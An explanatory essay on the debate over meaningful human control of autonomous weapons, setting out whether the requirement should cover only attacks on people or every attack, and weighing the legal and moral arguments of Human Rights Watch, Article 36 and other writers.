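# Meaningful human control over weapons: attacks on people only, or every attack

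## What meaningful human control means and what its scope decides

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people, not machines, keep real control over the use of force. The phrase dates from 2013 and was prompted by the prospect of autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Diplomats have argued over the phrase mostly in Geneva, where the states that have joined the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) meet and decide by consensus. *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2014), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a ban on such weapons, records that most of the governments that spoke at the first CCW meeting on the subject, in May 2014, wanted people to keep control over decisions to target and attack. The governments had not agreed what that control consists of, or whether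 it is needed only for attacks on people or also for attacks on tanks, radars, missiles and buildings.

The disagreement over targets matters a great deal in practice, because the best-known weapons that already find their own targets are designed to attack objects. Armies have munitions that search for tanks, and navies have guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles.

### From activation to strike

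Article 36 (2014), a British organisation that works on the control of weapons, used the sensor-fused munition to explain the problem to delegates. A commander fires the munition over an area of her choosing. Its sensors then search that area for objects that match stored parameters, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. When they detect a match, the munition detonates and drives a projectile into the object. After launch, the commander cannot affect which object the munition strikes; it strikes the first one that matches. Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, does much the same with radar. It compares each radar return with a stored target signature and keeps searching until it finds a valid target or destroys itself.

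A weapon's target profile is its stored set of sensor readings, which is only a stand-in for the thing the commander wants to hit. Tractors, lorries and school buses have warm engines, like tanks. Article 36 pointed out that any of them could fit the profile of an anti-tank munition, and that neither the makers nor the states that fielded such munitions had published which civilian objects do. In Afghanistan, the rules of engagement required a person to monitor a Brimstone engagement until impact, which led to new mechanisms for human oversight of the final choice of target.

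People exercise most of their control over such weapons beforehand, when they choose the target profile, the area and the length of the search. Norway said in its general statement to the May meeting, *CCW Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), that some highly automatic weapons already in use operate within such tight limits of space and time that people keep meaningful control over them.

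The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, calls the most important steps in using a weapon its "critical functions". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the ICRC counted four in 2014: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. By 2015 the ICRC had shortened the list to selecting and attacking, the version that Crootof quotes in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016). A drone can therefore take off, navigate and land by itself without being an autonomous weapon, so long as a person chooses the target and gives the command to fire. An artillery shell can be an autonomous weapon if its sensors let it select and attack a target. In 2014, however, most delegations took the CCW's term, "lethal autonomous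 weapons systems", to mean weapons that nobody had yet built, and France expressly left out existing automated systems.

### The rules that already govern attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought, applies to these weapons as it does to any other. Its main rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Seven terms from the protocol recur in the dispute over scope.

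- Attacks, in article 49, are "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Shooting down an incoming bomber is an attack, and so is shelling an unstaffed ammunition depot.
- Combatants are the members of the armed forces of a party to the conflict, apart from medical personnel and chaplains. They may take part in the fighting, and the enemy may attack them at any time unless they have surrendered, fallen into enemy hands or become incapable of fighting through wounds or sickness.
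- A civilian is anyone who does not belong to the armed forces. In case of doubt the attacker must presume that a person is a civilian. Civilians lose their protection only for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities.
- A military objective is an object that an attacker may lawfully strike because it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A tank is a military objective by nature; a school becomes one through use if soldiers place a gun in it. Some writers, Crootof among them, extend the term to combatants, but the Protocol's test concerns objects.
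- Distinction obliges the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times. They may direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause harm to civilians and civilian objects that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The deaths of enemy soldiers do not count as harm in this calculation.
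- Precautions are the steps that article 57 demands of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and call the attack off if it turns out that the target is not a lawful one or that the harm would be excessive.

The United States and Israel have not ratified the Protocol, but Crootof also treats distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The three rules apply to a strike on a radar as much as to a strike on a soldier, and they would still apply under every proposed scope. The choice of scope determines whether the people who order the strike on the radar must also maintain a specified degree of human control over it.

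### Where the phrase came from

"Human control" was a familiar expression before anybody put "meaningful" in front of it. A group of experts in Berlin warned in 2010 that people might lose such control over lethal force, and the US Department of Defense used the words in its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) appeared the following month. (The organisation takes its name from the Protocol's article on the legal review of new weapons.)

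Article 36 welcomed the minister's promise but doubted that it ruled anything out. The defence ministry's 2011 doctrine note had described a hypothetical drone that searches for a type of target and reports back to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be lawful if the controlling system correctly assessed the principles of IHL. Article 36 also observed that a person always sets some parameters of a mission. If that were enough, every conceivable weapon would be under human control.

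So the organisation asked for *meaningful* human control over *individual attacks*, and set three minimum requirements for it. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why a specific object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects the weapon will have there. A person must start the attack with a positive action. And those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

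Briefing papers for the CCW meetings of November 2013 and May 2014 spread the phrase "meaningful human control" among diplomats. The first, Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), contains an example that later writers have often used, in which a person presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. That person is in the loop but does not have meaningful control.

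The United States and Israel preferred "appropriate human judgment" to "meaningful human control". The phrase was already American policy. The 2012 directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the U.S. Delegation's *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015) repeated those words in Geneva. The phrase also fits an argument American delegates made in 2014, when they objected to talk of weapons making decisions because people set the criteria and the machine only matches its inputs against them. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a memorandum for the CCW meeting of April 2016, reports Israel's view that states already build appropriate human judgment into weapons at the design, testing and deployment stages, so a separate requirement of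 control is unnecessary. Human Rights Watch thought the two phrases aimed at much the same idea, but that "control" was more likely to secure the power to reverse a machine's decision on a particular attack.

### How much control, and over which attacks

The argument over "control" and "judgment" is about how much human involvement is needed. It is easy to confuse with the argument over which attacks need it.

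Crootof imagines three states that all endorse meaningful human control but disagree about how much control it requires. The first requires a person to approve each action of the weapon. The second requires only that a person can watch and veto. The third considers the original programming sufficient. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, tried to narrow this range by asking that a commander have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate on the target, and a means of rapidly suspending the attack. Crootof objects that these conditions would outlaw many ordinary weapons if they applied to all attacks. Two analysts she quotes remark that people have never been able to call back a projectile. She also warns that a commander might have to use a piloted bomber instead of a precision-guided munition, at greater risk to soldiers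 and civilians. She would therefore treat distinction, proportionality and precautions as minimum requirements, and reject any definition of control that increased the danger to people.

It is also unclear whose control counts. In *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Ekelhof (2018) describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound through cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, other people chose and vetted the target and estimated the civilian harm. The pilot flies to the release area, presses the switch when the aircraft's computer indicates the moment, and probably never sees the compound. Ekelhof concludes that many people share control across the targeting process, and that assessing only the operator and the weapon will misdescribe even conventional bombing.

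The question of which attacks looks simpler and has had less attention. UNIDIR noticed in 2014 that speakers were using the phrase without saying what humans should control, and used a heading to raise the question. Possible answers were the weapon system, its critical functions and the individual attack. Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, noted that others had used Article 36's formula in different ways. Article 36 had chosen "individual attacks" because commanders make their legal judgments attack by attack. Yet an attack may include several target objects, and the law does not fix how far apart they may be or how long the attack may last. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, worried that autonomy would stretch the term "attack" until a commander knew almost nothing about where force would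 be used. They insisted on control at the tactical level, with a new human order before the weapon moves from one attack to the next.

The degree of control required and the scope of the requirement affect each other. The strict conditions that Crootof criticises would be much easier to accept if they covered only attacks on people, since missile interceptors and anti-tank munitions would then be exempt. The American formula instead covers force against objects too, because it refers to "the use of force", but its phrase "appropriate levels" lets the amount of judgment vary with the circumstances.

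### Four answers on scope

Under the persons-only scope, the control requirement applies only to attacks on human beings. Its supporters usually argue on moral grounds that a machine should not determine who dies. People most associate this reading with Human Rights Watch, although its 2016 memorandum defines control over the selection and engagement of "targets" without specifying that they must be human. Amnesty International was more explicit in a 2014 submission to the UN Human Rights Council, describing the weapons at issue as able to select, attack, kill and wound "human targets".

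Article 36 held that every attack needs meaningful human control, whatever the target. Its 2014 paper states that concerns about autonomous weapons "are not limited to the killing of human beings" and includes injury, incapacitation and material damage to the human and natural environment among the harms. The organisation's legal argument also supports this scope, since a commander has to judge whether an attack is lawful when the target is a vehicle, just as she does when it is a platoon.

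In 2014 UNIDIR suggested, as a compromise, that states might permit one degree of autonomy in weapons aimed at equipment and another in weapons aimed at people. It was sceptical of the idea because armed forces have often used weapons for purposes their designers did not intend, and a weapon meant for equipment can do severe harm to civilians in a city. The idea later became the two-tier scope debated in treaty proposals since 2021, which would ban autonomous attacks on people and limit autonomous attacks on objects.

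The fourth answer is that the law needs no new requirement. The British government took this position in March 2013, when the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt told Parliament that existing IHL was "sufficient to regulate the use of these weapons". Britain also promised human control, but as policy rather than law. All sides can agree with the U.S. Delegation's *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015) that any use of such weapons must comply with applicable law, but the fourth answer adds that compliance is enough. Article 36 replied that existing rules do not expressly require meaningful human control. A government that thinks fully autonomous attacks are already unlawful should have no difficulty supporting a treaty that makes this explicit. If a government thinks they are lawful, its position shows why the treaty is necessary.

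Suppose an army fires a sensor-fused shell at a tank. Under the all-targets scope, the commander must have meaningful control over the attack, however that standard is defined. Under the two-tier scope, she may fire within set limits, perhaps on area and time. The persons-only scope adds nothing to her existing duties, unless the crew inside the tank makes this an attack on people. If existing law is all that applies, she has only those duties.

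### What states said at the start

The CCW's mandate of November 2013 concerned "lethal" autonomous weapons systems, a word that draws attention to killing. The UN official who opened the May 2014 meeting urged delegates to keep "the ultimate decision to end life" under human control, according to UN Geneva's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2014). Many governments also spoke of killing. Germany told the same meeting that it was indispensable to maintain human control over "the decision to kill another human being", and that November its representative spoke of "the decision about life and death", as Arms Control Today reported. At a 2015 meeting, the Czech Republic wanted meaningful human control over "the decision to end somebody's life", while Denmark asked for it over "[a]ll use of force", which on its face includes force against an empty vehicle.

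These sentences are weak evidence of settled positions, because a delegate who calls control over killing indispensable has not denied that other attacks need it too. Germany, for example, has also supported broader wording. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control* lists it with Austria, Croatia, Norway and Switzerland as strong supporters, at that first meeting, of human control over individual attacks, with no mention of who or what is under attack. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning and killer robots*, a report on the CCW's meeting of November 2015, Croatia, Germany, Ireland, South Africa and others wanted control "over all weapons and over life and death decisions". In 2014 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, used another formula, control over each decision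 to launch a "potentially deadly attack", which seems to include a crewed tank but not an unstaffed radar.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the African Charter, came closest to putting both scopes into law. Its November 2015 general comment on the right to life, quoted by Human Rights Watch, says that in armed conflict people should keep meaningful control wherever a machine has autonomy in "the selection of human targets or the use of force". Taken alone, "the use of force" covers a strike on an unstaffed radar. But the comment interprets a right that only people hold, and the phrase comes right after "human targets", so the drafters may well have meant force against people. If so, the second phrase extends control from selecting human targets to firing on them, and attacks on objects are not covered.

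## Human Rights Watch's case for human control over attacks on people

Human Rights Watch does not limit its demand for human control to attacks on people in any of its main texts on autonomous weapons. In its 2016 memorandum, its 2018, 2020 and 2025 reports and its 2026 statements, it asks for control over weapons, targets or the use of force in general. But its moral reasons are mostly about people, so readers who know those reasons better than the proposals can easily assume that it wants human control only over attacks on people.

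### What Human Rights Watch has asked for since 2012

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School published a 50-page report, *Losing Humanity*. They wanted a treaty that would "absolutely prohibit the development, production, and use of fully autonomous weapons", as quoted in New Rising Media's *Ban ‘Killer Robots’ Before It’s Too Late, Says Human Rights Watch* (2012). Article 36 had already suggested an outright ban that April, but Duck of Minerva, an academic blog, described Human Rights Watch as the most influential organisation to have joined the call so far. The ban would have covered fully autonomous weapons whatever they attacked, but the worry behind it was narrower, that such weapons would lack the human qualities that act as "checks on the killing of civilians".

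In April 2016 the same two bodies restated the ban as a requirement, in their memorandum for CCW delegates. Like Article 36, they wanted people to control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". Human Rights Watch described what the control covers with a phrase borrowed from Article 36, "what or whom" a weapon attacks, and the "what" would include an object such as a radar. One of the memorandum's precedents, a Hague convention of 1907, also concerns objects, in this case ships, though these usually have people aboard. It forbade states to lay unanchored contact mines at sea unless the mines became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them.

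Bonnie Docherty works for both Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic and has led the writing of several of their texts. In *Banning ‘Killer Robots’* (2018), she said that requiring meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions is effectively the same as prohibiting weapons without it. In May 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025) told an online consultation of the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that was drafting elements of a possible instrument, that it had "consistently called for meaningful human control over the use of force", but agreed that "absolute human control is not required".

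Attacking an unstaffed radar is also a use of force. But Human Rights Watch describes the danger in terms of killing, with phrases such as "killer robots" and "life-and-death determinations", and summaries tend to repeat this language. New Rising Media reported in 2012 that the proposed ban was on "fully autonomous killing machines".

### Judgement and empathy

An attack on an unstaffed radar station is a useful test of Human Rights Watch's reasons for human control. Suppose a commander launches a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and no civilians live near the station or depend on it. If a reason still calls for human control over this attack, it supports requiring control over every attack; otherwise, it supports control only where people may get hurt.

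Human Rights Watch began its 2016 case by arguing that any decision to use force calls for great care and respect for the value of human life. This requires "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation. The group said a machine cannot acquire that ability by processing more data about lawful and unlawful attacks, so people should hold the power to decide. The Holy See had told CCW delegates in 2015 that prudential judgement "cannot be put into algorithms".

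The claim about machines is partly empirical. Human Rights Watch's August 2018 report, *Heed the Call*, cited computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, who had examined numerous attempts to program ethics into robots. She found that robots whose behaviour one might call ethical could operate only in constrained environments. The studies she examined predate today's AI systems, so her finding is weak evidence about what a machine could do in 2026.

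The argument concerns any decision to use force, so it also applies to an attack on the radar station. How much human control it requires there depends on how much judgement is still needed after launch. If the weapon can reach only that station, and only in the next few minutes, the commander has already made every judgement the attack needs. If it can search a province for hours and strike any radar it detects, someone should judge each new target, but no one is in a position to do so.

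The argument from empathy rests on the fact that most people feel the weight of taking a life, and empathy for the victim can hold them back from killing even when the law would allow it. Empathy can have this effect only if people decide whom to target and when to fire, because a machine feels nothing. In 2018 Human Rights Watch quoted a retired US Army Ranger who had studied killing in war and concluded that in many circumstances soldiers will die before they can overcome their resistance to killing.

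Human Rights Watch conceded in the same report that machines would also be free of fear and anger, which can lead soldiers to harm civilians. The argument therefore holds only if soldiers' empathy saves more people than their fear and anger kill, which would be hard to establish. Distance probably weakens empathy too, since a gunner shelling a position twenty kilometres away cannot see the people there. Human Rights Watch has also accepted that the right to life does not require compassion, although compassion helps people to respect it. The argument gives no reason to want a person in control of an attack on the empty radar station, because nobody is there to feel empathy for.

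### Dignity

The argument from dignity depends least on the limits of technology. In the 2018 report it has roughly four premises:

1. Every human being has inherent worth.
2. Anyone who kills a person without understanding the value of that life and the significance of its loss violates that worth.
3. A machine can understand neither.
4. When an autonomous weapon attacks a person, the machine makes the decision to kill.

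An autonomous attack on a person therefore violates dignity even if the target is lawful and the machine never errs. For this reason, Christof Heyns, the former UN special rapporteur, asked separately whether such weapons can target properly and whether, even if they can, machines should hold the power of life and death over people. Human Rights Watch followed him in holding that dignity depends on the process behind a killing, not its consequences. The argument protects soldiers as well as civilians, but it does not apply to objects such as an empty radar station, which have no dignity.

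Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, and Sharkey herself have questioned whether dignity can support so much of the argument. An artillery crew that shells a trench at a map reference never sees the soldiers in it or thinks about any of them in particular. An anti-personnel mine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years after the soldier who laid it has gone home. It is hard to see how killing people in these ways respects them more than killing them with an autonomous weapon. In 2018 Human Rights Watch wrote that a killer must take into account "the worth of the individual victim", a standard by which most of the shelling in any war also violates dignity.

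Human Rights Watch can answer the half of the objection about mines more easily, because it opposes anti-personnel mines as well. It cites the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty as a precedent and points out that the treaty bans mines that the victim sets off but not mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. But the organisation says the trouble with mines is that nobody controls when they explode, which endangers civilians. A critic could accept all of that without believing that a mine violates the dignity of the enemy soldier it kills.

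A defender of the argument can answer the point about artillery by weakening the second premise, so that dignity requires only a deliberate human choice about the particular attack. Heyns complained to CCW delegates that autonomous weapons release force "without a sufficient level of deliberate human choice about the matter". The battery commander does not know her victims, but she chooses to kill the soldiers in a particular trench at a particular time, and she can understand what she is doing.

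The fourth premise is then doubtful, because a commander who activates an autonomous weapon also makes a choice. American delegates relied on this point when they objected to talk of weapons making decisions. If she sends the weapon to the same trench for the next ten minutes, her choice is about as specific as the artillery commander's. If she sends it to hunt soldiers across a district for a day, she does not know whom it will kill, where, or when. The revised argument supports tight human control over attacks on people, but not a ban on every weapon that finds people by itself.

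People often treat their enemies with less respect than a machine would. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) replies that people do violate rights, "sometimes egregiously", but they can also respect them, do so every day, and can face the consequences when they fail. It argues that many of a machine's failings, by contrast, are intrinsic and will not go away. This establishes that people can respect dignity, but not that they will do so in a given attack.

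The emphasis on process also has a drawback, since it counts against an autonomous weapon even if that weapon would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Crootof, who rejects any definition of control that increases the danger to people, would presumably choose the weapon. Human Rights Watch does not have to choose if it is right that autonomous weapons would endanger more civilians.

Since 2019 Human Rights Watch has also objected to the use of target profiles for people. A weapon that targets people has to recognise them by proxies such as weight, heat or sound, and the organisation argues that killing someone based on such data reduces a person to a data point. It now calls this "digital dehumanization". The objection does not apply to artillery, because a shell does not classify anybody. It is less clear why a machine that matches heat signatures dehumanises a soldier but a marksman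 who fires at a warm shape in a thermal sight does not.

Human Rights Watch also has a more practical worry, that a weapon may select targets by age, gender or race, whether because its designers intend this or because its training data is biased. In 2025 the organisation was particularly concerned about people of colour and people with disabilities.

### The right to life and the Martens Clause

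The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a central human rights treaty from 1966, forbids depriving anyone of life arbitrarily. *A Hazard to Human Rights*, Human Rights Watch's fullest argument from this right, starts with the police. An officer may kill only if force is necessary and proportionate to the threat, and if nothing less will protect life. A machine would have trouble with each condition. To judge necessity, it would have to infer a person's intentions from cues such as tone of voice or facial expression, and someone who is merely afraid of the machine may look threatening to it. To judge proportion, it would have to weigh circumstances that no programmer foresaw. It also could not persuade anyone to put down a weapon. Killings by such a machine would therefore be arbitrary.

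Much of this does not carry over to war, where a soldier has no duty to try persuasion before attacking an enemy combatant. Human Rights Watch accepts that IHL determines which killings are arbitrary in armed conflict, so the argument there becomes a claim that machines would break the rules of distinction and proportionality. Some of its evidence comes from decision support systems, which help people choose targets but do not fire. Tools that rely on mobile phone data, for example, cannot establish with certainty who has the phone.

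Human Rights Watch qualifies some of its claims about present technology with "at least at this point", but considers it "implausible" that machines could ever do what the right to life requires. The UN's Human Rights Committee, which interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, was less categorical in 2019, saying that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons unless they have established that their use conforms with the right to life.

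An attack on the empty radar station cannot kill anyone. If a family lives in the farmhouse next door, however, the right to life applies, even though the target is still a radar. The right protects people whether or not the weapon selected them. The objection to target profiles does not cover the family, because the weapon never profiled them.

Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* reports that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, based a different argument on the same right in November 2026. He argued that states must protect their populations by curbing the spread of potentially lethal weapons to unauthorised users, and that the most effective way to do this is to prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target human beings". His office had warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly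 obtain such weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Türk's argument does not depend on how well machines judge, and it does not cover weapons that attack radars.

*A Hazard to Human Rights* also covers peaceful assembly, non-discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. The first three concern what the weapons, or the surveillance needed to build them, would do to people. The argument about remedies also applies to attacks on property, since a family whose house a machine has destroyed needs someone to hold responsible too.

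In 2018 Human Rights Watch had already tied the moral reasons to a provision in the law of war, the Martens Clause. The clause dates from 1899 and now appears in Additional Protocol I. In cases that no treaty covers, it keeps "civilians and combatants" under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Experts disagree about whether it is a source of law in its own right, a guide to interpretation, or only a reminder that customary law still applies.

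As evidence of public conscience, Human Rights Watch cited a 2013 survey of Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter. In it, 55 per cent of respondents and 73 per cent of active-duty military personnel opposed the trend towards using fully autonomous weapons. They objected to the weapons as a class, but the Martens Clause protects people, and there is nobody to protect in an attack on an unstaffed radar.

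### The treaty model of 2019 and 2020

Human Rights Watch was coordinating the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in November 2019, which gave it a chance to put its reasons into treaty form. Docherty and her students at the Harvard clinic wrote the campaign's *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In February 2020 she published answers to frequently asked questions, and in October Human Rights Watch and the clinic set out legal precedents for each element in *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020).

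The treaty would cover every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor inputs, including weapons already in service. Its scope is wide so that every troublesome design is examined, but most of its restrictions are narrower. It would impose three kinds of obligation.

- States would have a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. The drafters tied the duty to conduct and not to a type of machine, so that it would extend to technology nobody has foreseen and to the police as well as to armies.
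- States could not develop, produce or use two classes of weapon. One consists of weapons that by their nature lack meaningful human control, for instance because machine learning has made them too complex for their users to understand. The other consists of weapons that select and engage people.
- All other weapons that select and engage targets would need safeguards to keep them under meaningful human control. Operators might have to understand how the weapon works before they activate it, and the treaty could set minimum standards of reliability or limit the area and duration of an operation.

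Docherty divided meaningful human control into three kinds of components. Some concern the operator, who needs to understand the surroundings and the weapon and to have time to deliberate. Others concern the technology, such as whether a person can intervene after activation. The rest are limits on the operation, including the type of target, "personnel or material". Restricting a weapon to objects therefore helps keep it under control, though in her view no single component is enough.

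The ban on weapons that target people would apply "regardless of whether they operate under meaningful human control". For example, a gun might guard a fenced strip of ground and fire at any warm shape the size of a person. A soldier who knows the strip is empty, switched the gun on a minute ago and can switch it off may well have meaningful control of it, but the treaty would still prohibit it. The ban must therefore rest on the objection to target profiles, because an objection about who makes the decision would no longer apply once the soldier had enough control. Docherty credited the idea to a paper on target profiles that Richard Moyes of Article 36 had published three months earlier.

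This ban took some time to become a firm demand. In 2019 Docherty wrote that the treaty "could" include it. *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Docherty's answers from February 2020, presented it as part of the proposal. That October Human Rights Watch described the class as weapons that target people "in morally or legally unacceptable ways". This wording suggests that acceptable ways might exist, but Human Rights Watch counted reliance on weight, heat or sound as unacceptable, which leaves little room for them. In 2025 it asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, without that qualification.

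The weapon that hunts radars would fall under the treaty but outside the second ban, so an army could use it provided that people kept meaningful control. Docherty gave a similar answer about Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, and Phalanx, an American gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Both react to their sensors, but they work within tight parameters, let a person override them, and "target munitions rather than people". She thought the final treaty would be unlikely to restrict them.

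The model thus requires human control whatever the target, as in the all-targets scope, and also bans autonomous attacks on people, as in the two-tier scope. Human Rights Watch kept this structure in 2025, when it said that at least 129 countries supported negotiating a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

### What Human Rights Watch asked for in 2026

By January 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts had a draft that delegates called the rolling text. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for two additions, both already in the campaign's model: a ban on weapons that target people and an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. It also accepted the draft's phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in place of "meaningful human control", because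 "the characterization is more important than the specific term". Human Rights Watch agreed with the many states and observers who wanted to delete the word "lethal", which emphasizes killing, from the name of the weapons.

In June, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) dealt with software that helps people choose targets. It left out autonomous weapons because the organisation had separately asked for a treaty on those. It called for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states had, among other things, brought every system used in military operations under meaningful human control. One concern was that commanders would defer to a machine on whether "a person or object" is a lawful target, which covers mistakes about buildings as well as people.

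Human Rights Watch continued to call for a ban on weapons that target people, but not as a condition for starting negotiations. On 1 September Docherty, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), told the group that the prohibitions should extend to such weapons but that this could wait for negotiations. On 12 November, days before the CCW's review conference, the organisation joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in pressing for those negotiations to begin. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), they requested a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Anews reported that the conference instead agreed to continue its work for another two years.

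## The case for human control over every attack, whatever the target

Human Rights Watch's moral arguments are much weaker when nobody is near the target. Supporters of human control over every attack rely more on the law of targeting, which applies to a strike on an unstaffed radar station just as it does to one on a platoon.

### The argument from the law on attacks

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires the people who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions to protect civilian objects as well as civilians. This takes judgement about a particular place and time, such as whether a radar guides missiles or airliners and whether anyone has moved into the building beside it. A machine has no duties under the Protocol, so a person must make these judgements. She can make them only if she controls the attack closely enough to know what it will hit. According to this argument,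 every attack therefore needs such control.

Roff and Moyes inferred from the duty to take precautions that commanders also have a duty to keep control over attacks. They also inferred that the drafters of the Protocol meant people to use their judgement "on an attack-by-attack basis". This second inference is weak, because the drafters had little reason in 1977 to ask whether anything but a person would decide on an attack. Their wording may therefore reflect an assumption rather than a rule.

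A government could accept the rest of the argument and still say that existing law makes a new requirement unnecessary. Roff and Moyes's worry that autonomy will stretch the term "attack" answers this objection. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy every enemy radar in a province over the next week, and treats the whole week as one attack. She verifies the targets and weighs the civilian harm only once, at the start, so by the last day she is relying on week-old information. She can still claim to have followed every rule. A requirement of control over each individual attack would stop her, provided that states also agreed on how much one attack can include. The problem is the same whether or not there are people in the radar stations.

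The law supports human control over every attack, but the amount of control depends on how quickly the facts might change. The Protocol does not specify how long before the explosion a person must make her judgements. If she launches at a known radar that the weapon will reach in two minutes, her judgements will almost certainly still hold when it arrives. The argument therefore does not show that someone must watch the weapon until it strikes.

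Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguished two views of what the requirement adds to the law. On one view, human control is a principle for designing and using weapons so that armies can obey the existing rules. On the other, which they call maximalist, it is a separate rule, and a weapon could satisfy distinction and proportionality and still be illegal. Horowitz and Scharre asked the maximalists what problem remains once a weapon satisfies the existing rules, and found three answers in their writings:

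- If a weapon strikes the wrong target by mistake, there may be nobody to hold accountable.
- People may hand over moral judgements, such as how many civilian deaths an attack is worth.
- A malfunctioning weapon could attack a large number of wrong targets.

All three problems can arise when a weapon is searching for lorries. The maximalist case therefore also supports human control over every attack, although these problems are serious mostly because of the harm to people.

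### What control over an individual attack would involve

Article 36's formula, control over "individual attacks", settles where people must exercise control but says little about how. Roff and Moyes started from two premises: that it is broadly unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that the person in Article 36's fire-button example is not really in control. Neither premise mentions what the force is applied to. They then listed four elements that increase human control over any technology:

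- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It works within known limits, degrades safely when it fails, and lets its operators find out why it acted as it did.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome she wants, the technology and the setting in which it will operate.
- A person starts the process while her information is still current, and there is some way to intervene in time.
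- People are accountable for what they did or failed to do.

On this account, a commander usually has less control if the weapon is less predictable, the surroundings are more complex, the area is wider or the search is longer. These are matters of degree, and Roff and Moyes regarded deciding how much control is enough as a political choice. They allowed another machine to intervene, because some systems act faster than people can, and "timely" intervention could mean anything from picoseconds to days. A missile interceptor might pass this test, although one machine stopping another is a weak form of human control.

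The three conditions that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had proposed in 2014 are much stricter, especially in the full wording that Crootof quotes. The commander or operator must be aware of the target area and able to perceive and react to anything that has changed since she planned the attack. She must take an active mental part in the attack and deliberate on whether it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental and accidental effects it may have.

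These conditions resemble the precautions in article 57, but the Protocol requires only feasible steps to verify a target. The committee demanded "full" awareness, as well as a means of stopping the attack in every case.

### Crootof's objection

Crootof objects that these conditions would outlaw many ordinary weapons. She relies on Horowitz and Scharre, who observe that people have attacked without perfect knowledge of the target area "since at least the invention of the catapult". An artillery crew, for example, cannot react to what happens at the target after firing.

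Horowitz and Scharre used the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, knows about the target only from sensors and computers, and relies on computers to guide the missile. They thought that this pilot has meaningful human control, and they wanted a definition that fits the way people already use weapons. Their definition has three components: (1) the people who use the weapon make informed, conscious decisions; (2) they know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful; and (3) the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, ensure that they can control it effectively. The definition doesn't require anyone to watch the target or be able to abort the attack. CNAS (2015) told CCW delegates that these ideas help to explain how people control weapons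 that are not autonomous, but took no position on whether the CCW should adopt the concept.

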